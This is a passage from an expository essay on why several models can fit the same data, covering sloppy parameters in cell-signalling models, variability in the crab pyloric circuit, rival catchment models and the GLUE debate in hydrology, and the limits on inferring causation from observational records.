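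To test whether scarce data were the problem, the team calculated how tightly much better data would constrain the parameters. They assumed that each model was exactly right, that an experimenter could record every chemical in it, and that there were 100 times as many data points as parameters, each accurate to 10%. In most of the models, many parameters still had a 95% interval whose upper end was more than twice its lower end. The team calculated these intervals from the eigenvalues rather than from repeated fits, so they are approximate for the least constrained parameters.

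If one eigenvalue is a millionth of another, it takes a million times as many readings of the same kind to determine its parameter combination equally well. A different kind of experiment can constrain that combination far more efficiently, and Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would not produce a sloppy pattern.

### Why loose parameters can give tight predictions

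For small errors, the uncertainty of a prediction follows from the same eigenvalues. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the prediction changes as the parameters move along eigenvector i. The variance of the prediction is then

g₁²/λ₁ + g₂²/λ₂ + …

A small eigenvalue makes a term large unless the prediction barely responds to that combination of parameters. Preston and colleagues similarly note that a combination of parameters can have a small variance even when each parameter has a large one. In the example of the two substances, the recorded total constrains the sum of the rates much better than it constrains either rate, and the sum is nearly all one needs to predict the total again.

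Measuring the parameters one at a time can give worse predictions than fitting them to the total. Suppose a chemist isolates each substance and measures its decay rate to within 10%. If both measurements are too high, the predicted total could be wrong by 0.07. To keep the error below about 0.005, the chemist would have to measure each rate to within about 0.7%. Fitting the total can leave each rate uncertain by 10% and still predict the total to within 0.005, because the errors it allows in the two rates nearly cancel.

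Gutenkunst and colleagues worked out what this would mean for the PC12 model, in which the prediction of Erk activity with PI3K blocked depends on 24 of the 48 parameters. To match the precision that Brown and colleagues had achieved by fitting all the parameters together, an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within 25%, which would be difficult for even one rate inside a living cell. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 would probably make the prediction useless, even if the experimenter measured the other 23 precisely. In the case that the team examined most closely, the prediction was much less precise than the one from the collective fit, even though each parameter was known more precisely.

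Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that modellers should concentrate on predictions rather than parameter values. That advice is sound for predictions that depend on the same combinations as the recorded data, but it offers no protection for a prediction that depends on a combination the data left loose. The two substances again provide an example:

| | Rates 1 and 1 | Rates 0.9 and 1.1 | Rates 1.1 and 1.1 |
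|---|---|---|---|
| Total at t = 1 | 0.736 | 0.739 | 0.666 |
| Total at t = 2 | 0.271 | 0.276 | 0.222 |
| Total at t = 10, in millionths | 91 | 140 | 33 |
| Amount at t = 1 if someone removes the second substance at the start | 0.368 | 0.407 | 0.333 |

The models in the first two columns agree closely on the total at early times, but by t = 10 one predicts about 50% more of the material than the other. This difference hardly matters if the total is needed only to within 0.01, but it matters a great deal if the material is a poison that must fall to a safe trace. The models' predictions also diverge when the second substance is removed, because the two rates can no longer compensate for each other. Exchanging the rates of the two substances leaves the total exactly the same, so if the rates are 0.9 and 1.1, no record of the total can show whether removing the second substance would leave 0.407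 or 0.333.

For the PC12 cells, the predictions under new interventions held up. According to White and colleagues, the data behind them already included some experiments in which researchers had disabled parts of the network. Those experiments probably helped to constrain the combinations of parameters that the predictions depended on. Data from undisturbed cells alone might not have done so.

If the fitted parameter sets disagree about a prediction, the modeller knows not to trust it. But the sets are all versions of the same model, so comparing them can't reveal an error they share. Gutenkunst and colleagues point out that a single pathway in a model may stand in for two parallel pathways in the real cell. A drug that blocked only one of the real pathways would leave the other working, so all the fitted sets could agree about the drug's effect and be wrong.

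### Does sloppiness depend on how one writes the model?

The eigenvalues depend on the units chosen for the parameters, and that choice has nothing to do with the system. Changing a parameter's unit from metres to nanometres multiplies its numerical value by a billion and divides its sensitivity by a billion. If its effects do not overlap with those of other parameters, its eigenvalue falls by a factor of 10¹⁸. In the example with two substances, measuring the loose combination in a unit 12 times as large makes the two eigenvalues practically equal, although the data and the possible curves do not change. White and colleagues note that a suitable change of parameters can give the eigenvalues any positive values.

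Gutenkunst and colleagues used the logarithms of the parameters. This is one choice among many, but it removes the dependence on units, since changing a unit only adds a constant to a logarithm. They also tested whether the wide range of eigenvalues in the PC12 model came from its mixture of very large and very small numbers, by setting all its concentrations and rate constants to 1. The eigenvalues then spanned a factor of about 100,000, so the model was still sloppy.

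Sloppiness is also different from a lack of practical identifiability, as White and colleagues argue, because sloppiness concerns the ratios between eigenvalues while identifiability concerns their size. Preston and colleagues describe the loose combinations in sloppy models as practically unidentifiable, and in published biological models they usually are. When parameters are expressed as logarithms, an eigenvalue of 1 leaves a combination uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, which White and colleagues take as a rough boundary for identifiability. A model with eigenvalues from 100 to 100 million would be sloppy, but the data would determine every combination to within about 10%. Researchers have designed a set of experiments that should fix all 48 parameters of the PC12 model while leaving it sloppy. The reverse can also happen, since a model with one very fast process and several slow ones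 may have a single undetermined parameter and no sloppiness among the rest.

Information geometry addresses the problem of units by studying the set of outputs that a model can produce. Each setting of the parameters gives a list of predicted readings, which one can plot as a point. Changing the parameters' units, or taking their logarithms, relabels the points without moving them. The shape they form therefore depends on the model and the measurements, not on how the parameters are written.

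This shape can be worked out for the two substances if the instrument takes readings only at t = 1 and t = 2. As the rates run from zero to infinity, the first reading can take any value from 0 to 2, but for a given first reading, the second can vary by at most 0.5. The possible outputs form a strip that is longer than it is wide. Its edges correspond to simpler models in which the substances share one rate, one of them never decays, or one disappears immediately. If the errors in the readings are much larger than 0.5, one cannot tell where the output lies across the strip, whatever units one uses. White and colleagues describe the outputs of typical sloppy models as having many such widths, each smaller than the last. When the parameters are expressed as logarithms, the widths are roughly proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues.

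The geometry also shows that some parameters remain poorly constrained however they are rescaled. If the first reading is at t = 1, raising a decay rate from 10 to infinity changes that reading by less than 0.00005. Replacing the rate k with e^(−k) would shrink this infinite range to a very short one, but the readings would distinguish the values within it no better than before.

So the widths answer the objection about units, but they help less in predicting the result of a new experiment. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026) examines an earlier geometric analysis of an electricity generator connected to a grid, which used a model with 11 adjustable parameters and readings from three to five seconds after a disturbance. The paper objects that the geometric construction doesn't explain why the pattern occurs, when it should fail or what it implies beyond that one experiment. The widths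 have the same limitation in the two-substance example, where the strip's greatest width doubles from 0.5 to 1 if the instrument records the first substance alone at t = 1 instead of the total at t = 2.

### The same rhythm from different nerve circuits

The parameter sets that fit the PC12 data are competing descriptions of one kind of cell, but in some nervous systems, different sets may each be correct for a different animal. The pyloric circuit is a small group of nerve cells that drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Three types of cell fire bursts of electrical pulses in a fixed order, and the rhythm is regular enough to compare precisely between animals.

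Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified circuit of three neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, then ran all 20,250,000 combinations. In 4,047,375 of these circuits (20%), the neurons fired in the right order. For a stricter test, they measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. They found that 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) fell within the normal range on all 15.

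Across these normal circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from no connection to one strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. The seventh, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, was weak in 99.9% of the circuits, as it is in real animals. The team then picked one normal circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 others that came within 10% of it on every feature. Most synapses in this group still covered the full range.

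The simulations show that widely different circuits could produce the rhythm, but not that animals actually have such different circuits. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question the inference from possible circuits to real ones, and whether searching a database of simulations can adequately settle the matter. Measurements support a more moderate version of the claim. *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* cites experiments in which individual components of the same identified neuron varied two- to sixfold, far less than the roughly hundredfold range of synapse strengths in the simulations.

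Researchers can look for differences that the normal rhythm hides by heating the cells. In crabs, the cells' relative timing hardly changes between 7 and 23°C, according to *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012). In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the cells that set the pace of the rhythm in 14 crabs and warmed them from 11 to 31°C. Three of these pacemakers sped up throughout, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped, some gradually and others abruptly. The differences in speed between animals did not grow significantly up to 19°C, but grew sharply at higher temperatures.

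Rinberg and colleagues attribute this variety to differences in the cells' electrical properties, though they inferred these differences and did not measure them in each crab. They support this explanation with simulations in which pacemakers that behaved very similarly at 11°C could diverge greatly when hot, and small differences in the settings at 11°C determined how a pacemaker failed. A recording at 11°C would therefore be a poor guide to how an individual crab's circuit copes with heat.

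In the winter of 2011–12, the sea where the researchers' crabs came from was 6 to 8°C warmer than normal. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* reports that these crabs had an entirely normal rhythm at low temperatures, but that it persisted up to 36 or 37°C, a much higher limit than the researchers had seen in previous years. The animals' history had altered their circuits in a way that recordings of the rhythm's speed at ordinary temperatures did not reveal.

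Other disturbances also expose differences. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) analysed recordings from 426 crabs in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*. Under standard conditions the rhythm was usually regular, but changing the temperature or acidity, or cutting the nerve that brings chemical signals to the circuit, could produce many kinds of irregular firing. When researchers blocked one electrical current, the effect varied substantially from crab to crab. *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response* suggests that this is because some circuits rely on that current more than others.

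Modellers now try to find the whole range of circuits that fit a recording. Testing every combination of parameter values soon becomes impractical as parameters are added. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network on simulations to estimate how probable each parameter setting is, given a recording and a prior. Their method can show several separate groups of settings that fit equally well, though the prior still determines how probable each group is relative to the others.

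A collection of circuits that fit the data can still support some firm predictions about new conditions. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, built 100 model circuits with similar rhythms but widely different values for their 34 conductances, which set the strength of each electrical current. They then changed the conductances at random, 1,000 times for each size of change, and counted how often the rhythm survived. The circuits tolerated different amounts of change, but in all 100, changes to the currents within the neurons disrupted the rhythm more than equally large percentage changes to the synapses. The recorded rhythm may therefore be enough to predict which kind of change is more disruptive, even though it does not determine how large a change a particular animal's circuit can tolerate. However, one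 search procedure produced all 100 circuits, so other circuits with the same rhythm might not follow this pattern.

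## Rival models of the same river

Hydrologists can rarely experiment on a whole valley the way researchers experimented on crabs' nerve cells, so they work mostly from records of weather and river flow. They have argued for decades about how many models fit such records and what to do with those models.

A catchment is the area of land that drains to one point on a river, and a catchment model calculates the flow past that point from the daily weather over the area. SIMHYD, a model common in Australia, tracks water in three stores: on plant leaves, in the soil and in the groundwater. Seven parameters control how the stores fill and empty. Water can reach the river by three routes, but a gauge records only the total flow. Overland flow occurs when rain falls faster than the soil can absorb it. Interflow moves sideways through the soil, and SIMHYD combines it with runoff from ground that is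 already saturated. Baseflow seeps out of the groundwater and keeps the river running in dry weather.

### A year of rain and flow

Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 mm of rain in a year and the river carries away 600 mm, measured as a depth of water spread over the whole area. If the ground holds as much water at the end of the year as at the start, the remaining 400 mm must have left some other way. If the catchment is watertight, all of it evaporated (counting the water that plants give off). If the catchment leaks, 300 mm could have evaporated while 100 mm seeped into deep rock and left without passing the gauge. Any other split between evaporation and seepage fits the annual totals equally well.

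Suppose a warmer climate raises evaporation by 10%, while rain and leakage stay the same. Evaporation in the watertight catchment rises to 440 mm, so the flow falls to 560 mm. In the leaky catchment, evaporation rises to 330 mm and the flow falls to 570 mm. A town that needs 565 mm would run short if the catchment were watertight, but not if it leaked.

Daily records contain more information than annual totals, because the river's response to a storm depends on how wet the soil already is. But they may still constrain estimates of evaporation very little. In *Multivariate calibration can increase simulated discharge uncertainty and model equifinality* (2026), Pool, Fowler and colleagues fitted the SIMHYD model to the flow of twelve Australian rivers. The parameter sets that best matched the flow reproduced the pattern of evaporation only marginally better than randomly drawn ones.

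Measuring the evaporation directly would solve this, but it is difficult over a whole catchment. Keith Beven (2002), in *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment*, remarks that hydrologists all accept the conservation of mass, though none could demonstrate it by measurement for a catchment of any useful size. Pool and colleagues still faced this problem. They had evaporation estimates from satellites and instrument towers, but the annual totals from both can be badly biased, so they scored their models on the timing and variability of evaporation and not on the total, which matters most in the example above.

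### Equifinality and the GLUE procedure

Beven took the term *equifinality* from the study of landforms, where similar hills can result from different processes and histories. In hydrology it means that many parameter sets, or many model structures, give acceptable simulations of the same catchment. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) argues that acceptable fits are usually scattered widely across the possible parameter values rather than clustered around the best one. The best-fitting set can also change with the period of data used. He concludes that modellers should keep all the acceptable models and use their disagreement to estimate the uncertainty of a prediction. Earlier hydrologists had mostly regarded multiple good fits as an obstacle to finding the one true model.

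In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley published a procedure for doing this, called Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE). It usually works as follows.

1. Choose a plausible range for each parameter and draw many parameter sets at random from those ranges.
2. Run the model with each set and score the simulated flow against the recorded flow.
3. Reject every set that scores below a chosen threshold. Hydrologists call the remaining sets "behavioural".
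4. Give each remaining set a weight that increases with its score, and scale the weights so that they add up to one.
5. Run the remaining sets for the period of interest and report a range for each day, such as the one that contains the middle 90% of the weight.

The modeller can revise the weights when new data arrive. Freer and Beven (2001), in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling*, point out that different sets may determine the edges of the range at different times, so the range can have a different shape in a flood than in a dry spell.

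A common score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(Qₜ − Sₜ)² / Σ(Qₜ − Q̄)²,

where Qₜ is the recorded flow on day t, Sₜ is the simulated flow and Q̄ is the average recorded flow. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that predicts the average every day scores 0. If the recorded flows on four days are 1, 2, 6 and 3, a simulation of 1, 3, 5 and 3 scores 0.86. So does a simulation of 2, 2, 5 and 3, though the two disagree about the first two days. Some ties between catchment models therefore arise because the score compresses years of flow into one number.

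GLUE can't break an exact tie. The watertight and leaky models of the annual totals would get equal scores, so the total weight of each kind would depend on how often the sampler had drawn it. With equal numbers of both, the average forecast would be 565 mm. With nine leaky parameter sets for every watertight one, it would be 569 mm. Modellers usually make every value in a parameter's range equally likely, but Beven acknowledges that what counts as equally likely depends on whether the scale is ordinary or logarithmic, just as it depended on the choice between speed and slowness in the seismic example.

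### A million runs for each river

In practice, the size of the ties varies greatly from river to river. In *Equifinality and Flux Mapping*, Khatami, Peel and colleagues (2019) ran SIMHYD with a million parameter sets for each of 53 Australian catchments, chosen because the model could reproduce their flow well. The best NSE scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.88. For every run close to the best score, the team calculated how much of the river's water had arrived by each route. They plotted the results on a triangular flux map, where each corner represents a river fed by only one route.

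| Catchment | Runs within 5% of the best score | How the water reached the river in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dombakup Brook | 252 | Mostly as baseflow, with little variation |
| Albert River | 592 | 45% to 90% as baseflow, nearly all the rest as interflow |
| Bremer River | 3,644 | From almost 95% interflow to almost 80% baseflow |
| Kandanga Creek | 1,270 | Shares varying by 50 percentage points or more |
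| Carmila Creek | 69,090 | Almost any mixture of the three routes |

("Interflow" here includes runoff from saturated ground.)

Khatami and colleagues also tried a much stricter threshold for Carmila Creek. Only 287 runs came within 1% of the best score, but they still covered about a quarter of the triangle. Dombakup Brook had nearly as many runs within 5% of its best score, but their simulations of where the water went were all much the same. The number of models that meet a threshold is therefore a poor guide to how much they differ.

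The spread of each parameter is also an unreliable guide. When the team accepted runs within 15% of the best score, the parameter distributions for the Bremer River and Kandanga Creek were almost identical, with one exception. But the flux maps were very different, because each route depends on several parameters together. The maps also understate the disagreement, because two runs with the same annual shares occupy the same point even if one sends the groundwater to the river in winter and the other in summer.

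### Different accounts of where the water goes

All these runs used one set of equations, but changing a parameter can also change a model's structure. Setting SIMHYD's leaf storage to zero, for example, removes that store. Hydrologists also have dozens of models with different stores and routes, and neural networks trained on river records need not contain any stores.

Khatami and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which Grayson and colleagues reproduced one river's recorded flow in two ways. In one version, rain fell faster than the soil could absorb it and ran off the surface. In the other, the runoff came from ground that was already saturated. The two versions agreed at the gauge but differed greatly in where and how the water moved across the land. Someone deciding where to plant trees to reduce erosion would need to know which version was right.

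If the flow record doesn't determine the model's structure, hydrologists have to choose it on other grounds. Khatami and colleagues cite a survey by Addor and Melsen, who found that in most of the cases they examined, they could clearly predict which model a study used from the first author's institution. The model's suitability for the task had a less obvious influence. Such a preference works like an inductive bias, but it is held by the profession rather than built into a program.

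Unrecorded starting conditions can also produce ties. Ebel and Loague, whose work Khatami and colleagues describe, simulated an experimental catchment under five different assumptions about conditions such as the water already in the soil. All five versions gave reasonable river flows, with NSE scores from 0.66 to 0.82. But when the simulated water pressure in the ground was compared with measurements at three places, four of the five scored below zero, meaning that they did worse than a constant average. The exception had an NSE of 0.76 for river flow, so the version with the best flow score was one of the four that simulated the pressure badly.

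### How much a small difference in fit should count

Critics of GLUE argue that it finds so many ties because it uses the data badly. Its scores are not probabilities, and the modeller chooses its threshold. A formal Bayesian analysis instead uses an explicit model of the errors to calculate how probable the recorded flows are under each parameter set. According to Beven, the critics' main objections are that GLUE can accept parameter sets that a proper analysis would reject, can bias the parameter estimates, and does not give the true probability of a future flow.

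The disagreement is easiest to see with numbers. In the simplest formal analysis, each day's error is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The likelihood of a parameter set, with the size of the errors fitted as well, is then proportional to

S^(−T/2),

where S is the average squared error and T is the number of readings. Take two runs for Carmila Creek, one with the best score of about 0.810 and one at 0.802, the edge of the 1% band. GLUE would give them practically equal weights. The lower-scoring run has an average squared error about 4% larger, and over ten years of daily readings this makes it less likely by a factor of more than 10³². By this standard, the 287 runs that Khatami and colleagues accepted are not tied at all.

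That factor depends on the errors being independent from day to day, which they usually are not. If a rain gauge misses a storm, the simulated soil may stay too dry for weeks and every day's flow will be too low. If each month of readings amounts to only one independent error, ten years contain 120 of them instead of about 3,650, and the factor falls from 10³² to about 12. So whether the runs tie depends largely on how much independent information the record contains.

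In his reply to the critics, Beven argues further that the real errors change in size, bias and persistence as conditions change, and that nobody can reliably separate the rain gauge's errors from the model's. One error can also hide another. After a long dry period, models often predict too little flow. A modeller can correct this by assuming that more rain fell than the gauges recorded. The simulated soil may then hold too much water, which the modeller can offset by assuming less rain in later storms. The fit improves, even though the adjusted rainfall may have little to do with the real rainfall. A statistical correction for persistent errors can likewise compensate for a wrong model without revealing what is wrong with it.

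The critics are still right that weights based on NSE scores take too little account of how much data there is. If the errors are independent and the model is correct, doubling the data should make the evidence against a worse parameter set far stronger. It squares the formal likelihood ratio but leaves the two sets' NSE scores, and the weights based on them, roughly unchanged. Beven allows modellers to use a formal likelihood within GLUE when the likelihood's assumptions hold. He also accepts standard statistical methods for short-term flood forecasting, where new readings continually correct the model. His objection concerns simulations meant to represent how a catchment works.

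The threshold for accepting a model is harder to defend. Beven admits that there is no clear boundary between acceptable and unacceptable models, and one early study accepted the best 30%. He proposes setting limits before running the model and accepting a parameter set only if its predictions stay within all of them. The limits depend on how accurately each quantity can be measured and on whether the instrument measures the same quantity that the model calculates. For example, a soil-moisture probe samples a few centimetres of ground, while a model may calculate an average over many metres.

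This test can leave very few models. Beven recounts how the geophysicist Frank Press applied a similar one to the Earth's interior in 1968, using vibration periods, seismic travel times, and the planet's mass and moment of inertia. Six of five million random models passed, and Press discarded three of those as implausible. The standard Earth model of the time also failed. In one study of a detailed catchment model, every parameter set failed 10 of the 13 limits. Researchers modelling algae in a Dutch lake had to widen their limits by half before any version passed. Modellers can always widen the limits, but Beven wants them to state their reasons, since rejecting every model can reveal a fault that generous limits would hide.

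Even with these limits, a GLUE range shows only what the accepted models predict, and it depends on which models the analyst tried. It is not a confidence interval in the usual sense, and Beven says it does not guarantee that a given proportion of future flows will fall inside it.

### When another kind of data makes the range wider

Pool and colleagues admit that until recently they expected a second kind of measurement to rule out some of the models that fit the flow, leaving a smaller group with more similar predictions. For each of twelve catchments, they drew 100,000 SIMHYD parameter sets and kept the best 100 by each of three criteria: flow alone, evaporation alone, and a score that combined the two.

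Adding evaporation data to flow data widened the average range of simulated flows in 11 of the 12 catchments. The occupied area of the flux map grew in ten of them, by between 2 and 27 percentage points, with the largest increase at Litchfield, from 14% to 41%. At Cow Bay the area shrank. If the new data had only removed some of the old models, the smaller area would have been part of the original one, but it was not.

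The sets that fitted flow and those that fitted evaporation mostly lay in different regions. At Litchfield, the sets that fitted flow sent water to the river mainly as interflow and baseflow, while those that fitted evaporation relied heavily on overland flow. The sets with the best combined scores were compromises scattered across or between the two regions, and many of them belonged to neither group.

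Pool and colleagues always kept 100 parameter sets, so the number of survivors could not fall. If they had required sets to rank in the top 100 for both flow and evaporation, none would have survived. That result alone is weak evidence, because two unrelated selections of 100 from 100,000 would share only 0.1 sets on average. The separation between the flow and evaporation groups is better evidence. They formed distinct clusters in 11 catchments when the team plotted a suitable pair of parameters, and in the twelfth when it plotted three. A looser threshold might have made the groups overlap, but it would also have let in worse fits.

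The satellite and tower measurements of evaporation gave similar results despite having different weaknesses, so Pool and colleagues suspect that the conflict comes from SIMHYD's structure, possibly its treatment of the soil, rather than from bad data. They say that finding the fault would take a fuller analysis. If they are right, the narrower range from flow alone was misleading, because the model could match the river's flow only by misrepresenting something else.

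This evidence reveals a weakness on both sides of the GLUE dispute. A formal analysis of the flow record would probably have concentrated on an even smaller region around the best fit, and so given even more weight to parameter sets that reproduce evaporation badly. But informal scoring can hide this failure too. Pool and colleagues set no minimum score, so their method returned 100 models whether or not any was acceptable. Limits of acceptability fixed in advance would have exposed the problem.

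Extra data can help rule out parameter sets when the model can represent what the data measure. Hartmann, Barberá and Andreo (2017), in *On the value of water quality data and informative flow states*, studied a limestone spring in southern Spain, using a model with ten parameters and 500,000 parameter sets. They had records of the spring's flow, dissolved nitrate and dissolved sulphate. Nitrate carries information about water passing through the soil and shallow rock, and sulphate about water that has been in contact with gypsum deep underground. Requiring a modest fit to all three records removed far more parameter sets than requiring a modest fit to any one of them. It also narrowed the range containing the middle half of the values for eight of the ten parameters.

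More data of these same kinds could still make the estimates worse. At times, water from a nearby river entered the spring, and the model could not represent this inflow. When Hartmann and colleagues included those periods, only five of the parameter ranges narrowed clearly, and the range of simulated flows grew. The average estimate of the shallow rock's storage capacity also rose from 24 mm to 76 mm. They could exclude those periods because they knew about the inflow from other evidence, including the water's electrical conductivity.

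Groundwater measurements have also given mixed results. Pool and colleagues cite one study in Catalonia where water-table data narrowed the range of simulated flows, and another in Norway where they widened it. In a Czech catchment, maps of saturated ground made no significant difference.

### What happens when conditions change

Few of these studies show whether the surviving models would still agree in a changed catchment. Pool and colleagues, for instance, used each record entirely for fitting and did not test the results on a separate period. The flux maps show how large a disagreement could be. Two runs for the Bremer River score within 5% of the best fit to the recorded flow, but baseflow supplies almost 80% of the water in the first and interflow supplies almost 95% in the second. If pumping from wells cut baseflow by a quarter and left the other routes unchanged, the river would lose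 nearly 20% of its flow in the first run and little more than 1% in the second.

Ordinary seasonal changes can be enough to reveal a model's flaws. Pool and colleagues describe a study of a South Korean catchment in which Choi and Beven found no parameter set of a widely used model that was acceptable in all the conditions they defined. The results suggested that evaporation and the decline of flow after rain should vary with the season in the model. Beven notes that GLUE forecasts rely on the assumption that future errors will resemble those in the record. He says that estimating how the acceptable parameters will change as a catchment changes is among the problems least likely to have a satisfactory solution soon.

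As with the parallel pathways in a cell, surviving models can share an error if they all leave out the same process. Beven's 2002 paper gives the example of pesticides in soil. The standard equation for how dissolved substances spread had worked well in laboratory columns of uniform material. When applied to fields, it predicted that pesticides that cling strongly to soil would stay near the surface, and soil samples seemed to confirm this because concentrations fell rapidly with depth. Researchers later found the same chemicals in field drains, streams and deep groundwater. The equation used an average water speed and so omitted the cracks and channels through which heavy rain can carry small amounts down quickly. Changing its parameters could not have revealed those routes, and the soil samples did not reveal them either. Detecting them in the field required frequent and expensive sampling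 during storms.

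## What watching without intervening cannot settle

In the earlier examples, models that fitted the same record often made different predictions about interventions such as pumping groundwater from a valley, blocking an enzyme in a cell or giving contraceptives to deer. They differed because the record did not determine some parameter, but they mostly included the same causal links between quantities. A record may also fail to show whether one recorded quantity affects another at all, even if the record is endless and has no measurement error.

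### Three models with the same correlation

Suppose a record contains two quantities, X and Y, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Together they follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with a correlation of 0.6. At least three kinds of model produce exactly this record. In the equations below, E, F and H are independent, unrecorded Gaussian variables with a standard deviation of 1.

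- X causes Y: X = E and Y = 0.6X + 0.8F.
- Y causes X: Y = F and X = 0.6Y + 0.8E.
- The hidden variable H causes both: X = 0.775H + 0.632E and Y = 0.775H + 0.632F.

These models are *observationally equivalent*: they give every possible set of passive observations the same probability. Among cases in which X happened to be 2, the average Y is 1.2 under all three. Setting X to 2, by contrast, replaces the equation for X and leaves the equation for Y alone, so Y responds only if X appears in its equation.

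| | X causes Y | Y causes X | H causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Y when X happens to be 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average Y when someone sets X to 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average X when someone sets Y to 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

An experimenter who can set only X still cannot tell whether Y causes X or H causes both. A later section covers how many interventions it takes to tell such models apart.

Infinitely many mixtures of a direct effect and a hidden common cause also fit the record. Suppose X affects Y with some strength c, so that Y = cX + R, and a hidden variable makes the remainder R vary together with X. If R has a variance of 1 − 1.2c + c² and a covariance with X of 0.6 − c, the record is the same for every value of c. If c = −1, for example, setting X to 2 would bring the average Y to −2, even though high values of X and Y go together in the record. The data therefore don't limit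 the size of the effect or determine its direction.

Recorded data limit the possible effects of an action when the outcome Y can take only certain values. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients took a drug and 400 of those 500 recovered. If all 1,000 had taken it, between 400 and 900 would have recovered, depending on how many of the other 500 would have recovered with the drug. A record of a million similar patients would give the same range, from 40% to 90%.

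### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorts questions into three layers: association (what one observation implies about another), intervention (for example, what will happen if we double the price), and counterfactuals (what would have happened if someone had acted differently). A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds. Pearl argues, however, that we cannot answer questions about interventions from statistical data alone, or counterfactual questions from experiments alone.

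Elias Bareinboim and colleagues turned this into a theorem about structural causal models. Such a model has an equation for each recorded variable, which gives its value in terms of other variables and unrecorded influences. It also has a probability distribution for those influences. The three models of X and Y are examples. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) explains that the hierarchy *collapses* for a model if probabilities at a lower layer determine those at a higher one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) restates the theorem as saying that the hierarchy collapses only for a set of models of measure zero. This means that almost every model has a rival that gives the same probabilities at the lower layer but different ones at the higher layer.

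"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. Each model corresponds to a point in a space whose coordinates are the probabilities the model gives to counterfactual outcomes. The exceptional models take up none of the volume of that space, just as a line takes up none of the area of a square, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution over the space has zero probability of being exceptional. But the world need not work like a random draw, and exceptions exist. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* presents language models as one, because their unusual structure makes all three layers coincide for certain questions about their output.

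For the step from observations to interventions, the result holds in every case, not just almost every case. Ibeling and Icard note that if hidden common causes are possible, observations alone never determine the model. The mixtures of X and Y show why, since a hidden variable can offset any effect one chooses for X.

Intervening is usually not enough to determine counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who recovered with a drug would have recovered without it. A trial can determine this if everyone recovers with the drug and nobody recovers without it. In an example from Ibeling and Icard, one coin determines X and a second determines whether Y copies X or does the opposite. If X is taking a drug and Y is recovering, half the patients recover only if they take the drug, and the other half only if they don't. In a trial, 50% of each group would recover. The same would happen if the drug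 did nothing and half the patients recovered anyway, so even a perfect trial of unlimited size cannot distinguish a world where every patient's recovery depends on the drug from one where nobody's does.

Ibeling and Icard prove that data cannot, in general, verify that a system is one of the exceptions, because the set of exceptions is also small in a topological sense that rules out statistical verification. Data therefore cannot verify any assumption strong enough to let researchers infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments in general. This holds even when researchers know the order in which the variables take their values.

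### Assumptions that make a passive record sufficient

The theorem covers every structural causal model, so a researcher who can rule out most of them in advance may avoid its conclusion. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the whole field as depending on assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Some of these assumptions are plausible in particular cases.

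According to Ibeling and Icard, a passive record determines the whole model if its equations are linear, its noise is not Gaussian and no hidden variable affects more than one of the recorded ones. For example, let X be the roll of one die, and let Y be X plus the roll of a second die. For every value of X, Y has six equally likely values. But the range of X depends on Y. If Y is 12, X must be 6, but if Y is 7, X can be anything from 1 to 6. A linear model in which Y causes X could not produce this pattern, because independent noise would spread X equally widely at every value of Y. If X and the noise were both Gaussian, the spread would be even in both directions, and the record would not show which variable was the cause.

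When Y is the sum of a die roll X and a second roll, a record of X and Y cannot rule out a hidden cause. The same record could arise if someone rolled a die in secret, reported the result as X, and added a second roll to the secret one to get Y. Changing the reported X would then not affect Y. The shape of the noise therefore shows which variable affects the other only if we already know that no hidden cause links them.

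If researchers have recorded the common cause, they can compare cases in which it had the same value. In the third Gaussian model, X and Y are unrelated among cases with the same H. If they don't have the common cause on record, they may still have an *instrument*, a variable Z that affects X, shares no causes with Y and can influence Y only through X. Any relationship between Z and Y must then come through X, so the effect of X on Y is

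c = covariance of Z and Y ÷ covariance of Z and X.

If Z has a correlation of 0.5 with X and 0.3 with Y, and all three have a standard deviation of 1, then c is 0.6, whatever hidden causes X and Y share. If Z has no correlation with Y, then c is 0.

A natural experiment arises when chance or an outside event provides such a variable. For example, a school with too many applicants may allocate places by lottery. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so comparing their later exam results shows the effect of being offered a place, even though nobody held the lottery for research. But if the losers' parents respond by hiring tutors, the comparison no longer isolates the school's effect, and the exam results alone may not reveal the problem. Written accounts can also supply information that a passive record lacks, because people often report what happened when someone intervened.

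### When the record includes actions

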